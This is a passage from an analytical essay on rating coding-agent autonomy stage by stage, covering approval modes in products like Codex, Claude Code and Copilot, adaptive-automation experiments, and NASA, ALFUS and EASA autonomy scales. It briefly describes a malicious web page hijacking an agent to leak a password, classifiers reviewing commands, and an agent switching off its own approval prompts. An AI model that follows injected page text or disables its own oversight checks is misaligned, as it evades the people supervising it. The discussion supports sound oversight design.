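| 6 | Writes and runs a script that prices 1,000 sample orders | Analysis or action |
| 7 | Edits the line that rounds the price | Action |
| 8 | Adds a test for the extra cent | Action |
| 9 | Runs all the tests again | Acquisition or action |
| 10 | Saves the change to the project's history | Action |

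Six of the ten calls are easy to place in a stage, but each of the other four could fit two stages. None of the ten clearly belongs to analysis or decision.

The agent runs the tests to gather information about which ones fail. But the tests run the shop's own code, which might create orders in a database or send a confirmation email. If someone has connected the tests to the live database by mistake, the agent changes real orders when it runs them. A radar sweep does not move the aircraft it detects, so air-traffic researchers had less reason to worry that gathering information would have side effects. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, test runners that Codex starts have the same limits on files and network access as everything else it runs.

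Fetching a web page can leak information as well as gather it. The agent has to send an address to someone else's server, and an agent that a malicious page has hijacked could put a password in that address. Deep Agents Code, a coding agent from the software company LangChain, asks for permission by default before web searches and page fetches, as it does before edits and shell commands. It never asks before reading a local file, according to LangChain's *Approval modes*.

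An outside tool connected to Codex can be tagged as both read-only and destructive. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex always asks for approval if the destructive tag is present, whatever the other tags are. The need for approval therefore depends on the call's possible effect rather than its purpose.

Analysis and decision are hard to find in the list because they happen between the tool calls. After pricing the sample orders, the model works out that the shop rounds the price before subtracting the discount, and chooses to move the rounding to the end. Both steps can happen in a single response that ends with a request to edit the file. The harness acts only on a complete response, so it can't stop the agent between the diagnosis and the choice. In a control room, by contrast, separate programs can predict a conflict and recommend a manoeuvre, and a designer can leave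 out either one.

Stages also occur inside one another. To write the script, the agent has to find out what an order looks like, work out which orders might trigger the bug, choose some of them and run the calculation. It goes through all four stages to complete one part of the whole job's analysis stage. The 2000 paper allows stages to repeat in cycles, but a rater also has to know which cycle she is rating, and writing a separate profile for every sub-task is impractical in a run with hundreds of tool calls.

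### Choosing what to work on

Once the agent has found the rounding error, it might correct only the price calculation, check whether the invoices have the same error, or look for past customers who are owed a cent. Choosing among these tasks is different from choosing how to move a line of code, but the four stages do not separate the two kinds of choice.

Sheridan's earlier work left this choice to the person. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which examines how developers supervise coding agents, starts from his account of a human supervisor's job, which has five stages of its own: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. When she plans, the supervisor sets the goals, constraints and strategy, then she turns them into instructions for the machine. That suits an autopilot, which has no goals until a pilot enters them. But a coding agent that receives a one-sentence request has to set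 most of its intermediate goals itself.

An agent could also choose the main goal. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) describes a future level at which an agent continuously monitors an organisation's data and picks out problems worth investigating. On the working scale, an agent that fixes reported bugs and one that looks for bugs itself are both rated 2-2-2-2 if neither has to ask permission.

Other stage models include goals. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) describes how Michael Lewis classified agents in 1998 using Donald Norman's seven stages of computer use, which begin with establishing a goal. One of Lewis's types automates everything except setting the goal and forming the intention, as a price-comparison site does. Adding a goal entry to the stage profile would raise the number of possible profiles from 81 to 243, so for most purposes a note such as "works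 only on request" would be easier.

### Classifying the person's part

These problems are serious for anyone labeling what an agent is doing at a given moment, but they matter much less if the profile describes where a person takes part. The rater then asks who chooses what the agent reads, who works out the cause of the bug, who chooses the fix and who carries it out, without having to place each tool call in a stage. A test run needs a label only if the agent has to ask before starting it. In that case the developer is approving a command, so her approval counts under action even though the command is meant to find something out.

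Describing an agent's autonomy stage by stage works only if people can step in at points that correspond to the stages in real agents. With current coding agents, people can step in when the agent reads, plans or runs commands, but not during analysis.

Agents can usually read without approval, at least inside the project. Even the strictest approval policy in Codex lets the agent run read operations known to be safe. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents help scientists run large computations. These agents can inspect logs, events and documentation without approval, which keeps diagnosis quick when a computation fails.

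Planning often has its own mode. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a mode in which the coding agent can search the code and propose changes but can modify only its own plan files. Claude Code's plan mode is looser because the agent can run shell commands while it explores. Depending on the session, the developer approves those commands, a classifier reviews them, or they run with almost no checks. According to Anthropic, the developer can also open the finished plan in a text editor and change it before the agent continues. Level 1 for decisions can therefore involve anything from glancing at the plan to rewriting it thoroughly.

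Some products separate decisions from commands. GitHub (2026) says the permission levels for its Copilot agent in the code editor Visual Studio Code control which actions or decisions need a person. According to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, Copilot at the Bypass Approvals level runs every tool without asking but still stops when it can't continue until someone makes a decision. At the Autopilot level, it approves its own actions and works until the task is complete. Claude Code's optional Proactive style is nearly the reverse of Bypass Approvals, because it makes the agent work more independently while the permission prompts stay on.

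None of these controls makes an agent stop after reaching a diagnosis and wait for someone to confirm it. A developer who wants that has to put it in her instructions and depend on the model to follow them. Permission modes are more reliable because the harness enforces them. Anthropic notes that asking Claude Code in the chat to change its mode doesn't work, so the developer has to use the program's own controls. When a profile lists a 1 for both analysis and action, the harness therefore enforces the level for action by blocking commands, but the level for analysis may depend on the model following an instruction.

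Action has the opposite problem, because this one stage covers actions with different controls. By default, agents in *PegasusAI Studio* can edit files in the user's project without asking, but they need approval to submit a computation or to write anywhere else in the user's home folder, where a change could alter the agent's own permissions. The action level is 2 for project edits and 1 for the other actions, so a profile has to name the actions it covers. A single level for the whole agent has the same difficulty, and the system's developers simply call this arrangement "approve".

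OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that changes who reviews requests to leave the sandbox, from the user to a second agent. The sandbox and the approval policy stay the same, but the level for those actions rises from 1 to 2 on the working scale because no person sees the request.

### Four settings in order

Four common ways of using a coding agent have these profiles, with the action entry covering changes to the project's code:

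| Setting | Profile | The developer's part |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Chat with pasted code | 0-1-1-0 | Finds the relevant code, judges the answer and makes the edit |
| Planning only | 2-2-1-0 | Reviews the plan and makes the edits herself |
| Approval of each command | 2-2-2-1 | Allows or refuses each edit and command |
| Unattended in a sandbox | 2-2-2-2 | Reads the result |

In the chat, the developer copies the pricing code into a message. The model offers an explanation and a corrected line, and she decides whether to believe the explanation before using the line. In planning mode, the agent finds the code itself and uses its own diagnosis to choose what to read next, so both early stages are at level 2. A rater could reasonably argue that the chat is also at level 2 for analysis, since nobody approves the model's reasoning there either. That rating would not change the order of the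 four settings.

When each command needs approval, the agent chooses the fix and asks the developer to approve it. In an unattended Claude Code run that skips the permission checks, the few requests that would still need a person fail automatically because nobody is there to answer them. The working scale has no value for an action that the agent is not allowed to take and that no person takes either.

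Each of these settings is a higher level than the one before it, so a reader with the table could identify them by the numbers 1 to 4 alone. *PegasusAI Studio* uses three named levels. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes, so this level covers both chat and planning. "Approve" is the default. At "autopilot", the agent acts without confirmation, but the developers have not yet moved any kind of action to that level. All the agents can read freely, so there is little need for a separate acquisition level.

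The order reflects how much the agent does without a person, but it is a poor guide to how safe the setting is. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an artificial environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and only about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts did. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful because the projects weren't their own, and Anthropic was making the case for its new default. Developers working on their own code might refuse dangerous commands several times as often and still miss many of them. A 1 for action means that a person had a chance to stop the command, but a reader can't assume that the person would have noticed the danger.

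Besides the name of the mode, a rater also needs to know which commands the user lets run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands do so. Many of these rules cover every Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A developer in Manual mode may believe her level for action is 1 when such a rule has effectively raised it to 2. Auto mode ignores rules this broad, so more of her commands may be reviewed if she switches to it, though by a model.

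### A fifth setting

Now suppose the developer already knows what is wrong. She writes her own plan, which is to move the rounding step in every file in the pricing folder and then run the tests. The agent has to ask before it reads anything outside that folder. If the code doesn't match the plan, the agent has to describe what it found and let her confirm what that means. Otherwise it edits and tests without asking. Its profile is 1-1-0-2.

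Claude Code can enforce part of this arrangement. Its restriction on reading outside the working folders applies even in auto mode, which would provide the level of 2 for action. The developer would have to cover the rest in her instructions.

This setting has no place in the order because planning only, at 2-2-1-0, is higher for acquisition, analysis and decision but lower for action. If the developer's main worry is an unwanted change to the code, the agent that carries out her plan has more autonomy, because only that agent can change the code. If she worries more about losing track of how the shop calculates prices, the planning-only agent has more autonomy, because it finds the problem and proposes the solution.

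Setting 1-1-0-2 also can't be ranked against approval of each command, or against the chat unless later stages count for more. It ranks clearly below only the unattended agent. A manager who insists on giving it a single number may mislead a colleague. If she gives it the same number as planning only, he may assume that the agent can't edit files. If she puts it just below the unattended agent, he may assume that the agent chooses its own fixes and that nobody on the team understands them.

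A similar conflict can arise between settings that people select from a menu. Copilot with Bypass Approvals is roughly 2-2-1-2, if stopping for a person's decision is enough to put the decision stage at level 1. Claude Code in Manual mode with the Proactive style is closer to 2-2-2-1. The user answers questions about choices in Copilot and about commands in Claude Code. These are different jobs, and she might be good at one and careless at the other.

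Rating the four stages separately adds information when a person keeps an earlier stage of the job and hands over a later one, or when two settings leave the person different stages. It adds very little when each setting gives the agent everything the previous one did and something more, as many vendors' menus do. Developers who write their own plans, restrict what an agent reads or add permission rules are more likely to create a profile that doesn't fit this order.

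### Published ways of combining levels and stages

Researchers have already tried several combinations of levels and stages for language-model agents, and they have not agreed on what to divide.

An divides one particular task, an older adult's search for health information, and gives the agent a range of roles at each of five stages:

| Stage of the search | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent |
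| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Identifying what to find out | Waits for a request | Recommends information that might interest the person |
| Selecting sources | Searches where the person chooses | Chooses sources from her past searches |
| Forming the question | Receives her question | Writes search queries from her description |
| Digesting the results | Lists the top results | Summarises them and highlights what might interest her |
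| Updating what to find out | Waits for a new request | Suggests a change of direction |

Digesting the results also has a middle level, at which the agent summarises them on request. The table solves two problems that the four general stages leave open. It includes goals at the beginning, and its final stage allows one search to lead to another. The table can do this because it covers only one kind of job. It has no action stage, since the process ends with a better-informed person who still has to decide whether to see a doctor, and a coding agent would need a different table.

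The agents in Xia's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, control production equipment through digital twins, software models that track the state of real machines and pass commands to them. Xia uses a simpler division than the four stages, assessing automation separately for orchestration, which turns a task into a sequence of steps, and for execution. These correspond roughly to decision and action. Those two entries would be enough to distinguish the planning-only agent, which orchestrates without executing, from the agent that executes a developer's own plan, but they would not show that one reads the whole repository and the other only a folder.

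Xia also treats autonomy as something an engineer assigns to individual components. A single factory system can therefore plan freely while people keep control of dangerous operations, and Xia acknowledges that safety-critical conditions still need human intervention.

*Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies six levels, L0 to L5, to three phases of working with data: management, preparation and analysis. In data management, an L1 agent might suggest better settings for a slow database, which a person then applies. An L2 agent monitors the database, experiments with settings and changes them itself, but within a workflow that people designed. An L3 agent also designs the workflow, and people supervise.

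These phases are different jobs, and each contains all four stages. An agent that tunes a database gathers measurements, analyses them, chooses a setting and applies it, all within data management. Moving from L1 to L2 therefore raises the automation level of several stages at once. At L2 the agent chooses the settings while people choose the workflow, so the decision level depends on which job the rater is rating. On the working scale, the level could be 2 for the settings and 0 for the workflow. At L3 a single agent can run a workflow across all three phases, so there is less reason to give each phase its own level.

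Haase and Pokutta (2025), in *Beyond Static Responses*, connect levels to stages more directly. They classify language-model systems for social science research using the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the military strategist John Boyd described. Systems at the lowest level only act, which here means producing text in reply to a prompt. The next three levels add observing, orienting and deciding, in that order. Two higher levels cover groups of agents that learn from one another.

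Each of these levels keeps the phases of the one below, so a reader can work out the phases from the level. The scheme is therefore a single scale, and the phases explain its levels. The scale also describes what a system is able to do. In the email assistant example, an assistant at the level with the full loop monitors the inbox, resolves calendar conflicts and sends follow-ups without a prompt. An equally capable assistant whose owner approves every message would have the same architecture, and the scale has no obvious way to separate the two. It also has no natural place for an agent that carries out a developer's plan, observing and acting but leaving the decisions to her.

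Nobody appears to have tested whether different raters would apply any of these four schemes the same way. An presents the table as a potential framework and plans to measure how much autonomy older adults feel they have, not whether raters agree. Luo and colleagues place many existing systems on their scale and invite people at their tutorial to place their own agents on it, so the team could compare the answers fairly easily.

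A test of the stage profile could be just as small and have several developers rate the same five settings from the product documentation. They would probably agree most often about action, since a permission setting usually determines it. Cihon and colleagues had people rate agents from code and found fairly good agreement on human involvement for much the same reason. Analysis would probably be the hardest stage to rate, because no setting controls it and one person can defend two different ratings even for a simple chat about pasted code.

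## Describing levels that change during use

A rating based on product documentation holds only until someone changes the setting. The developer with the rounding bug might approve every command in the morning and let the agent run freely after lunch. The agent's action level would then rise from 1 to 2 with no change to the product.

Human-factors researchers call automation adaptive when its level, or the stage it applies to, changes during use. O'Hara and Higgins, in a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, note that other researchers see adaptive automation as a promising remedy for problems such as the loss of situation awareness in highly automated systems. The older approach divides the work between person and machine once, at the design stage. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists three traditional ways of doing this: giving each function to whichever does it better,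 automating everything possible, or choosing the cheapest arrangement.

Parasuraman and colleagues give two examples in which one fixed level would fit badly. In air defence, automation of all an aircraft's defensive measures could stay low or off until a sudden "pop-up" attack begins, then switch to a high level. The second example is the decision whether to stop when an engine fails during take-off. Early in the take-off run, the pilot has time to decide. Near the critical speed, above which the aircraft may not be able to stop on the remaining runway, a moment's hesitation can be too long. The decision could therefore be automated at a low level at first and at a high level a few seconds later.

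### Triggers and authority

An adaptive system needs something to measure, a rule for when to switch, and a change to make. Researchers have tried several kinds of trigger, and most have a plausible equivalent for a coding agent:

| Trigger | In a cockpit or control room | For a coding agent |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Critical event | A malfunction switches the automation on | A command that touches the live database needs approval |
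| Performance | The operator starts missing signals | Approval returns after the agent breaks the tests three times |
| Operator's state | Brain activity or heart rate suggests overload | The agent pauses if nobody has looked at its work for an hour |
| Model of the task | The computer follows a planned division of the work | Releasing the new code needs approval, but editing it does not |

A trigger can raise or lower the level of automation. The examples in *Adaptive automation*, a study of distracted driving, include a system that hands control back to an inattentive driver to re-engage her and one that takes over some of an overloaded driver's work. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* points out that people perform badly with too little work as well as too much, so a workload trigger needs both a lower and an upper limit.

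Johnson (2025) describes who or what changes the level, and when, as a central design choice. The systems that Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) describe adapt without a request from the user. *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback* describes a cockpit display that shows two pilots when one has much more work than the other and recommends that they share it out, but leaves any change to them.

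The working scale can also describe this authority. The authority is rated 0 if only the person changes the level, 1 if the machine proposes a change, and 2 if the machine makes the change itself. Authority to raise a level may differ from authority to lower it. A coding agent can usually lower its own level by stopping to ask a question, but it should not be able to raise its level by switching off its own approval prompts, because the prompts would then protect nobody.

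### Experiments that automated one stage at a time

Early experiments on adaptive automation mostly concerned monitoring and manual control. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) compared all four stages. Forty students each did two 20-minute trials of a simplified air-traffic task. Aircraft flew towards an airport at the centre of a radar screen, and the students had to clear each one for landing before it arrived or collided with another. They could see only a small part of the screen at a time, through a window they moved with a keypad. Clearing an aircraft took two clicks, one to open a radio link and another several seconds later to issue the clearance.

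Eight students worked manually throughout. The others, in four groups of eight, received help with one stage, which switched on and off during the trial:

| Stage | Help while the automation was on |
| :--- | :--- |
| Acquisition | The window searched the screen by itself and could lock on to an aircraft |
| Analysis | A table listed every aircraft with its speed, distance and any risk of collision |
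| Decision | A table listed the aircraft in the order in which to clear them |
| Action | A single click opened the link and issued the clearance |

The help came on or went off depending on the student's score in a side task on a second monitor, where she had to keep a moving pointer in the green part of a gauge. The researchers took a poor score as a sign of overload. The help came on when her score fell more than one standard deviation (a measure of how much her scores usually varied) below her practice average, and went off when it reached one standard deviation above that average. The gap between the two thresholds should stop the help from repeatedly switching on and off when her score hovers around a single value.

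While the automation was on, students with automated action cleared the largest share of aircraft, although the difference between stages was not statistically significant by the usual standard. In the second trial, they also outperformed the fully manual group when both were working by hand. On the gauge, students with automated acquisition or action did better than those with automated analysis. Kaber and colleagues conclude that people adapt more easily to changes in the automation of searching and acting than to changes in the automation of analysing and deciding.

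The analysis group also shows how a trigger can fail. The table gave students more to read, and their gauge scores were worse with it. But the rule removed the table only after their scores had improved, on the assumption that help would lighten their work. Once an overloaded student received the table, it was therefore likely to stay.

The comparison between stages isn't perfectly controlled. To even out the workload, the researchers showed the acquisition and action groups five aircraft at a time and the other two groups six. The analysis table also listed aircraft outside the window, so it helped with gathering information as well as interpreting it.

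Clamann's 2003 thesis, *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, supervised by Kaber, varied both the stage and who decided on the switch. Forty beginners did a similar pair of tasks. In one trial the computer suggested each change and the person had to accept it, and in the other the computer imposed it. During the automated periods, people did better with help for acquisition than with help for decisions, and better when the computer suggested the change than when it imposed it. Clamann found no evidence for his expectation that the extra work of answering suggestions would especially hurt people who had help for analysis or decisions.

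In a smaller study, *Situation awareness implications of adaptive automation for information processing*, Kaber, Perry and colleagues (2006) measured situation awareness by stopping the simulation at intervals and testing what people could recall about the aircraft. A pilot study found no significant differences between stages. The researchers then revised the measure by giving people cues and weighting the aircraft by relevance, and in the main experiment awareness improved with automated acquisition. That result needs repeating, because the experiment had only eight participants and used a measure revised after a null result. The performance results were more consistent, with people doing better in both the pilot and the main experiment when they had help with acquisition or action than when they had help with analysis.

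These findings agree fairly well, but they come from one group of researchers using similar tasks. In the 2002 experiment, much of the work was finding aircraft through a small window, so automating the search was likely to help. A job where all the data is in plain view but the choice is difficult could produce the opposite order. The help for analysis and decisions also came as tables that took time to read, and a better display might have helped more.

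Even so, the experiments give stage profiles some support. In the 2002 experiment, all four groups with help had the same switching rule, but their results differed by stage. A description such as "the level rises when the operator is overloaded" would have fitted all four groups and missed those differences.

### Losing track of the current level

Each change of level also gives the person one more thing to remember. Mode confusion occurs when someone acts as if a machine were in one mode when it is in another. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, a review of the field, cites research documenting such problems in complex automated systems.

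The students in the 2002 experiment had no warning before a switch. Kaber and colleagues suggest that people may experience unannounced switching as unreliable automation. They cite an experiment by Crocoll and Coury with unreliable automation, in which people given only information did better than those given recommendations or both. Unannounced changes may therefore do more harm at the decision stage. The 2002 experiment can't show whether this is true because no group received a warning.

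The most likely mistake with a coding agent is probably to assume that it isn't changing the code because it isn't asking for permission. That assumption is correct while every edit and command needs approval. After the developer grants blanket approval, an agent that asks for nothing may be rewriting forty files, and a developer who has forgotten that the prompts are off will be wrongly reassured. The opposite mistake, thinking the prompts are off when they are still on, usually wastes only time. For example, she might leave the agent to work overnight and find in the morning that it has been waiting since the previous evening for permission to run the tests.

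Showing the current profile on screen would help with both mistakes, but putting it in the documentation wouldn't, because documentation can't show what the developer has changed since she started.

### Three ways to report a changing profile

When levels change, a single profile describes one point on a path. Suppose the run on the rounding bug takes 40 minutes. For the first 20, the developer approves each edit and command, and the agent carries out ten of them. Tired of the prompts, she then grants blanket approval for the rest of the session, and the agent carries out another 70. There are at least three ways to report this:

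| Method | Entry for this run |
| :--- | :--- |
| Ceiling | 2-2-2-2 |
| Range with conditions | 2-2-2-1; action rises to 2 if the user grants blanket approval, and returns to 1 at the end of the session |
| Share of time | 50% at 2-2-2-1, 50% at 2-2-2-2 |

The ceiling is the shortest description and the most useful for a security rule, because it remains true whatever the developer does within her permissions. But an agent that runs unattended from the start has the same ceiling, so a colleague couldn't tell from it that the developer had approved anything.

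Recording a ceiling for each stage can also overstate an agent's autonomy. For example, an agent might have two modes. In one, 2-2-1-2, it asks about choices but acts freely. In the other, 2-2-2-1, it makes the choices but asks before acting. Taking the highest level at each stage gives 2-2-2-2, but the agent never works that way, because in each mode a person has a say in either the decision or the action. Listing the two permitted profiles would avoid the problem but make the entry longer.

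Developers learn the most about what to expect from a range with conditions. It needs to include the starting profile, what triggers a change, who can make the change, and the condition for changing back. The condition for changing back is easy to leave out, but it determines whether an approval expires with the session or still applies next month. The ranges in the AI Agent Index don't include such conditions.

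The conditions for switching levels still aren't enough to predict how often a system will switch. In the 2002 experiment, both groups followed the same rule, but the group with help for analysis switched significantly less often than the group with help for action.

Only the share of time shows what happened, so nobody can know it before the run. The share also depends on whether one counts time or actions. The developer approved the agent's actions for half of the run's time, but the agent carried out 70 of its 80 edits and commands, or 87.5%, without approval. It completed only 10 in the first half partly because it kept waiting for her. Neither figure shows whether the one risky command came before or after she stopped checking.

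Averages over many people leave out even more detail. The students in the 2002 experiment had help 26% of the time on average, but the standard deviation was 20 percentage points, and one student's automation never came on in either trial.

### Approval and interruption as users gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the share of Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval, where the agent runs without any manual approval. The share is roughly 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% by 750 sessions.

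Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience. Anthropic counts interruptions by turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. People with around ten sessions interrupt 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupt about 9%.

Anthropic interprets experienced users' more frequent interruptions as a change in how people supervise. In this view, new users check each action before it happens and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

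The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, so some of the rise could reflect who keeps using the product rather than changes in anyone's habits.

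A stage profile doesn't record interruptions. An agent with blanket approval is at level 2 for action whether the developer is watching every line or is away. The interruption rate gives some idea of how closely people watch, but it doesn't show whether they stop the agent at the right moments.

The agent also changes its level by stopping to ask the user. Claude Code does this more often than people interrupt it, and over twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for these stops. In 35%, Claude Code was offering the user a choice between approaches, which puts that decision at level 1. In another 21% it was gathering diagnostic information or test results, and in 11% it was asking for approval or confirmation before acting. One run can therefore pass through several profiles without anyone changing a setting. A range with conditions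 would have to include "when the model is unsure", which nobody can check in advance.

These figures limit how accurately a profile published at a product's release can describe its use. If Anthropic had published 2-2-2-1 as Claude Code's profile in autumn 2025, when the agent asked for approval by default, the action level would have been wrong for about a fifth of sessions by new users and more than two-fifths of those by the heaviest users. New users also gain experience quickly, since Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week in a later report.

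Linking the profile to a model version wouldn't solve this. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. The default has also changed since then, and a new user who starts in auto mode is at level 2 for action from the first session.

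Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice. It also argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action. Its interruption data can't show that watching an agent is as safe as approving each action, but its conclusion about autonomy doesn't depend on its argument against those rules. At release, a developer can publish the default profile, the ceiling and the conditions for moving between them, with a date and a version number. The developer can report the share of sessions at each level only later, from records of use.

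## Whether people can read and use a stage-by-level table

A default profile, a ceiling and a list of conditions still fit on a few lines, but recording an agent's different permissions for different tools takes up much more room.

Suppose the coding agent looking after the online shop has six tools: a file reader, an editor, a test runner, a command line, a web browser and a connection to the order database. It does three kinds of task: fixing bugs, adding features and updating the outside software libraries the shop depends on. The developer lets it edit files freely but wants to approve its use of the web and the database. She lets it choose its own bug fixes but wants to see a plan before it adds a feature or updates a library. A single profile can't record all this. If she rates each tool separately for each kind of task at each of the four stages, she needs 72 entries (4 × 6 × 3), and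 a company with thirty such agents needs 2,160.

Most of the 72 entries would be empty or would repeat the one next to them. The file reader changes nothing, so it needs no action level, and nobody sets one level of analysis for the editor and another for the test runner. The developer could instead set one level for each tool, plus one for analysis and one for decisions. Each of the three kinds of task would then need eight entries, for a total of 24. That is far fewer, but still more than a new colleague will read before giving the agent a small task such as fixing a typo.

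### NASA's table for spacecraft

In the early 2000s, members of a NASA team designing a flight-management system for a new crewed spacecraft disagreed about what autonomy meant and how to measure it. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003) describes the table they settled on, which has eight levels for each of four kinds of work: observing, orienting, deciding and acting. These four categories come from Boyd's military loop, and the team found them similar to the four stages in the 2000 paper.

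The table contains 32 definitions. Shortened, its fourth row looks like this:

| | Level 4 |
| :--- | :--- |
| Observe | The computer gathers and displays all the information and highlights what is relevant |
| Orient | The computer analyses the data and makes predictions; the person interprets them |
| Decide | Both rank the options; the computer's ranking takes priority |
| Act | The computer allows a set time for a veto, then acts |

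In a rating of 4-4-4-4, the last 4 means that the computer acts unless a person stops it, though a reader might take the rating to mean an evenly shared job. Proud and colleagues warn that a 5 for acting does not have the same costs or training requirements as a 5 for orienting. They also say that a reader must look at the whole scale to understand any one level, so the numbers are of little use without the table.

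The team applied the scale to 137 functions of the planned spacecraft. Giving each function four levels would have taken 548 ratings. Instead, the engineers divided the work finely enough to put every function under a single stage. Aborting a launch while the spacecraft is still on the pad, for example, became four functions with these recommended levels:

| Function | Stage | Level |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
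| Pad abort monitor | Observe | 4.00 |
| Pad abort evaluation | Orient | 5.74 |
| Pad abort decision | Decide | 5.84 |
| Pad abort execution | Act | 6.63 |

The last column is a stage profile, but a reader doesn't have to remember which position stands for which stage.

The decimals come from a questionnaire. Its version for decisions has 35 questions, including how much time is available and how well a person could understand what the function does. A spreadsheet turned the answers into two limits, the level people would trust and the level the costs and benefits would justify, and the team used the lower one. If every function takes 35 answers, rating all 137 functions takes 4,795 answers from each person. Proud and colleagues concede that this can be "tiresome".

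They were also worried about bias, so a high answer pointed to more autonomy on some questions and less on others, which made it harder for raters to steer towards the result they wanted. They suggested averaging the answers of several people with different backgrounds, but published no figures on how closely raters agreed. They had not yet calibrated the formula, so a 5 from the questionnaire did not reliably correspond to a 5 in the table. The results could only show that one function leaned towards more automation than another.

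The published results suggest that the table was longer than it needed to be. Thirty of the 137 functions concern observing, and 29 of them have a recommended level of exactly 4.00, while the other has 3.78. The uncalibrated formula may have produced this uniformity, but the team could still have replaced the thirty entries with a sentence giving the shared level and the one exception.

The scheme still grew to 52 definitions. *Methodology for Prototyping Increased Levels of Automation for Spacecraft Rendezvous Functions* (Hart, 2007) describes a later version that keeps the eight levels of automation and adds five levels for how work is split between the ground and the spacecraft, with both sets defined for each stage. In a 2005 pilot study, NASA used this version to write 21 requirements for how a new crewed spacecraft would approach and dock with another. The study recommended the method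 for the rest of the programme.

After choosing the levels, the team rewrote each of those requirements to state who had the authority to decide. Under one of them, in effect, the person and the computer both do the task and the computer's answer takes priority. The table helped specialists agree on a level, and other readers could understand the requirement without decoding the numbers. A company could follow the same two steps to describe its agents.

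Hart then built prototypes of two decision tasks for which the method recommended level 4. The first works out how long the crew can delay an engine burn, and reached the recommended level. The second judges whether the spacecraft is in an acceptable position to begin its final approach. It reached level 4 for part of the task but only level 2 overall, because a person still had to judge how accurate the navigation was and how much the computer's warning mattered. One level was therefore too coarse to describe even one stage of one function.

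For explaining satellites to lawmakers and officials, other spacecraft engineers have proposed a single scale of six levels.

### Tables for air traffic and unmanned vehicles

NASA's engineers gave every stage eight levels and tried to keep the steps about the same size. Save and Feuerberg's 2012 taxonomy for European air traffic varies the number by stage, with five levels for acquiring information, five for analysing it, six for decisions and eight for actions, or 24 in all. The taxonomy is based on theoretical work and an analysis of 26 examples of automation on the ground and in aircraft.

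With scales of different lengths, the designer doesn't have to invent levels just to fill a row. But a 5 is the top of the scale for information and only partway up the scale for actions, so a reader has to remember the length of each scale as well as the order of the stages. The taxonomy allows 1,200 profiles (5 × 5 × 6 × 8), compared with 4,096 for NASA's table and 81 for the working scale. Evidence of how consistently people rate systems with the taxonomy is hard to find.

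The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems) leaves out the stages. *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2003) divides autonomy by task complexity, environmental complexity and human involvement, and adds a set of quality factors. These ratings apply at three tiers: part of a system, a whole system, or several systems working together. Rating a robot's arm, the robot and its team on the first three factors would take nine ratings before considering quality, so a table without stages can still be long.

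*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Pavek and colleagues, 2006) describes a detailed model, which the working group was building as a spreadsheet, and a separate summary model. Having both makes sense if the person who rates a vehicle and the person who reads the rating have different jobs. But the summary has to come from the detailed ratings by a known rule, or nobody can check it.

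*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang and Messina, 2007) set out measurements for each of the three main factors and discussed military, homeland security and manufacturing uses. It is less clear how many people went on to use the measurements. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a page from a robotics course, says the method has drawbacks that prevent people from applying it directly. It describes an alternative that predicts what a vehicle could do alone, whereas ALFUS relies on tests of how the vehicle performed. One course page is weak evidence that engineers abandoned the scheme, and the working group continued. According to Huang's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I*, the group later became a subcommittee of SAE, which defined the six levels for cars.

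By the time of the debate over Kaber's article, some researchers had lost patience with describing automation by levels. Jamieson and Skraaning wrote that work on levels had "lost its momentum", in a commentary quoted by EE World. Sheridan, whose ten-level scale had started much of this work, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science. He expected designers of large systems to keep relying mostly on experience and trial and error. If he is right, designers can use a questionnaire like NASA's to remind themselves what to consider, but not to calculate the correct level.

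### The European aviation agency's ladder

Regulators still use levels. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) combines the stages into a single scale for AI in aviation. EASA (2026) set out the current wording in September, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. The last column below applies that wording by analogy to the coding agent's five settings.

| Level | What the AI does | Closest coding-agent settings |
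| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, without direct interaction with the user or a link to decisions | None of the five |
| 1 | Supports a person in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | Chat; planning only |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Approval of each command; carrying out the developer's own plan |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Unattended |

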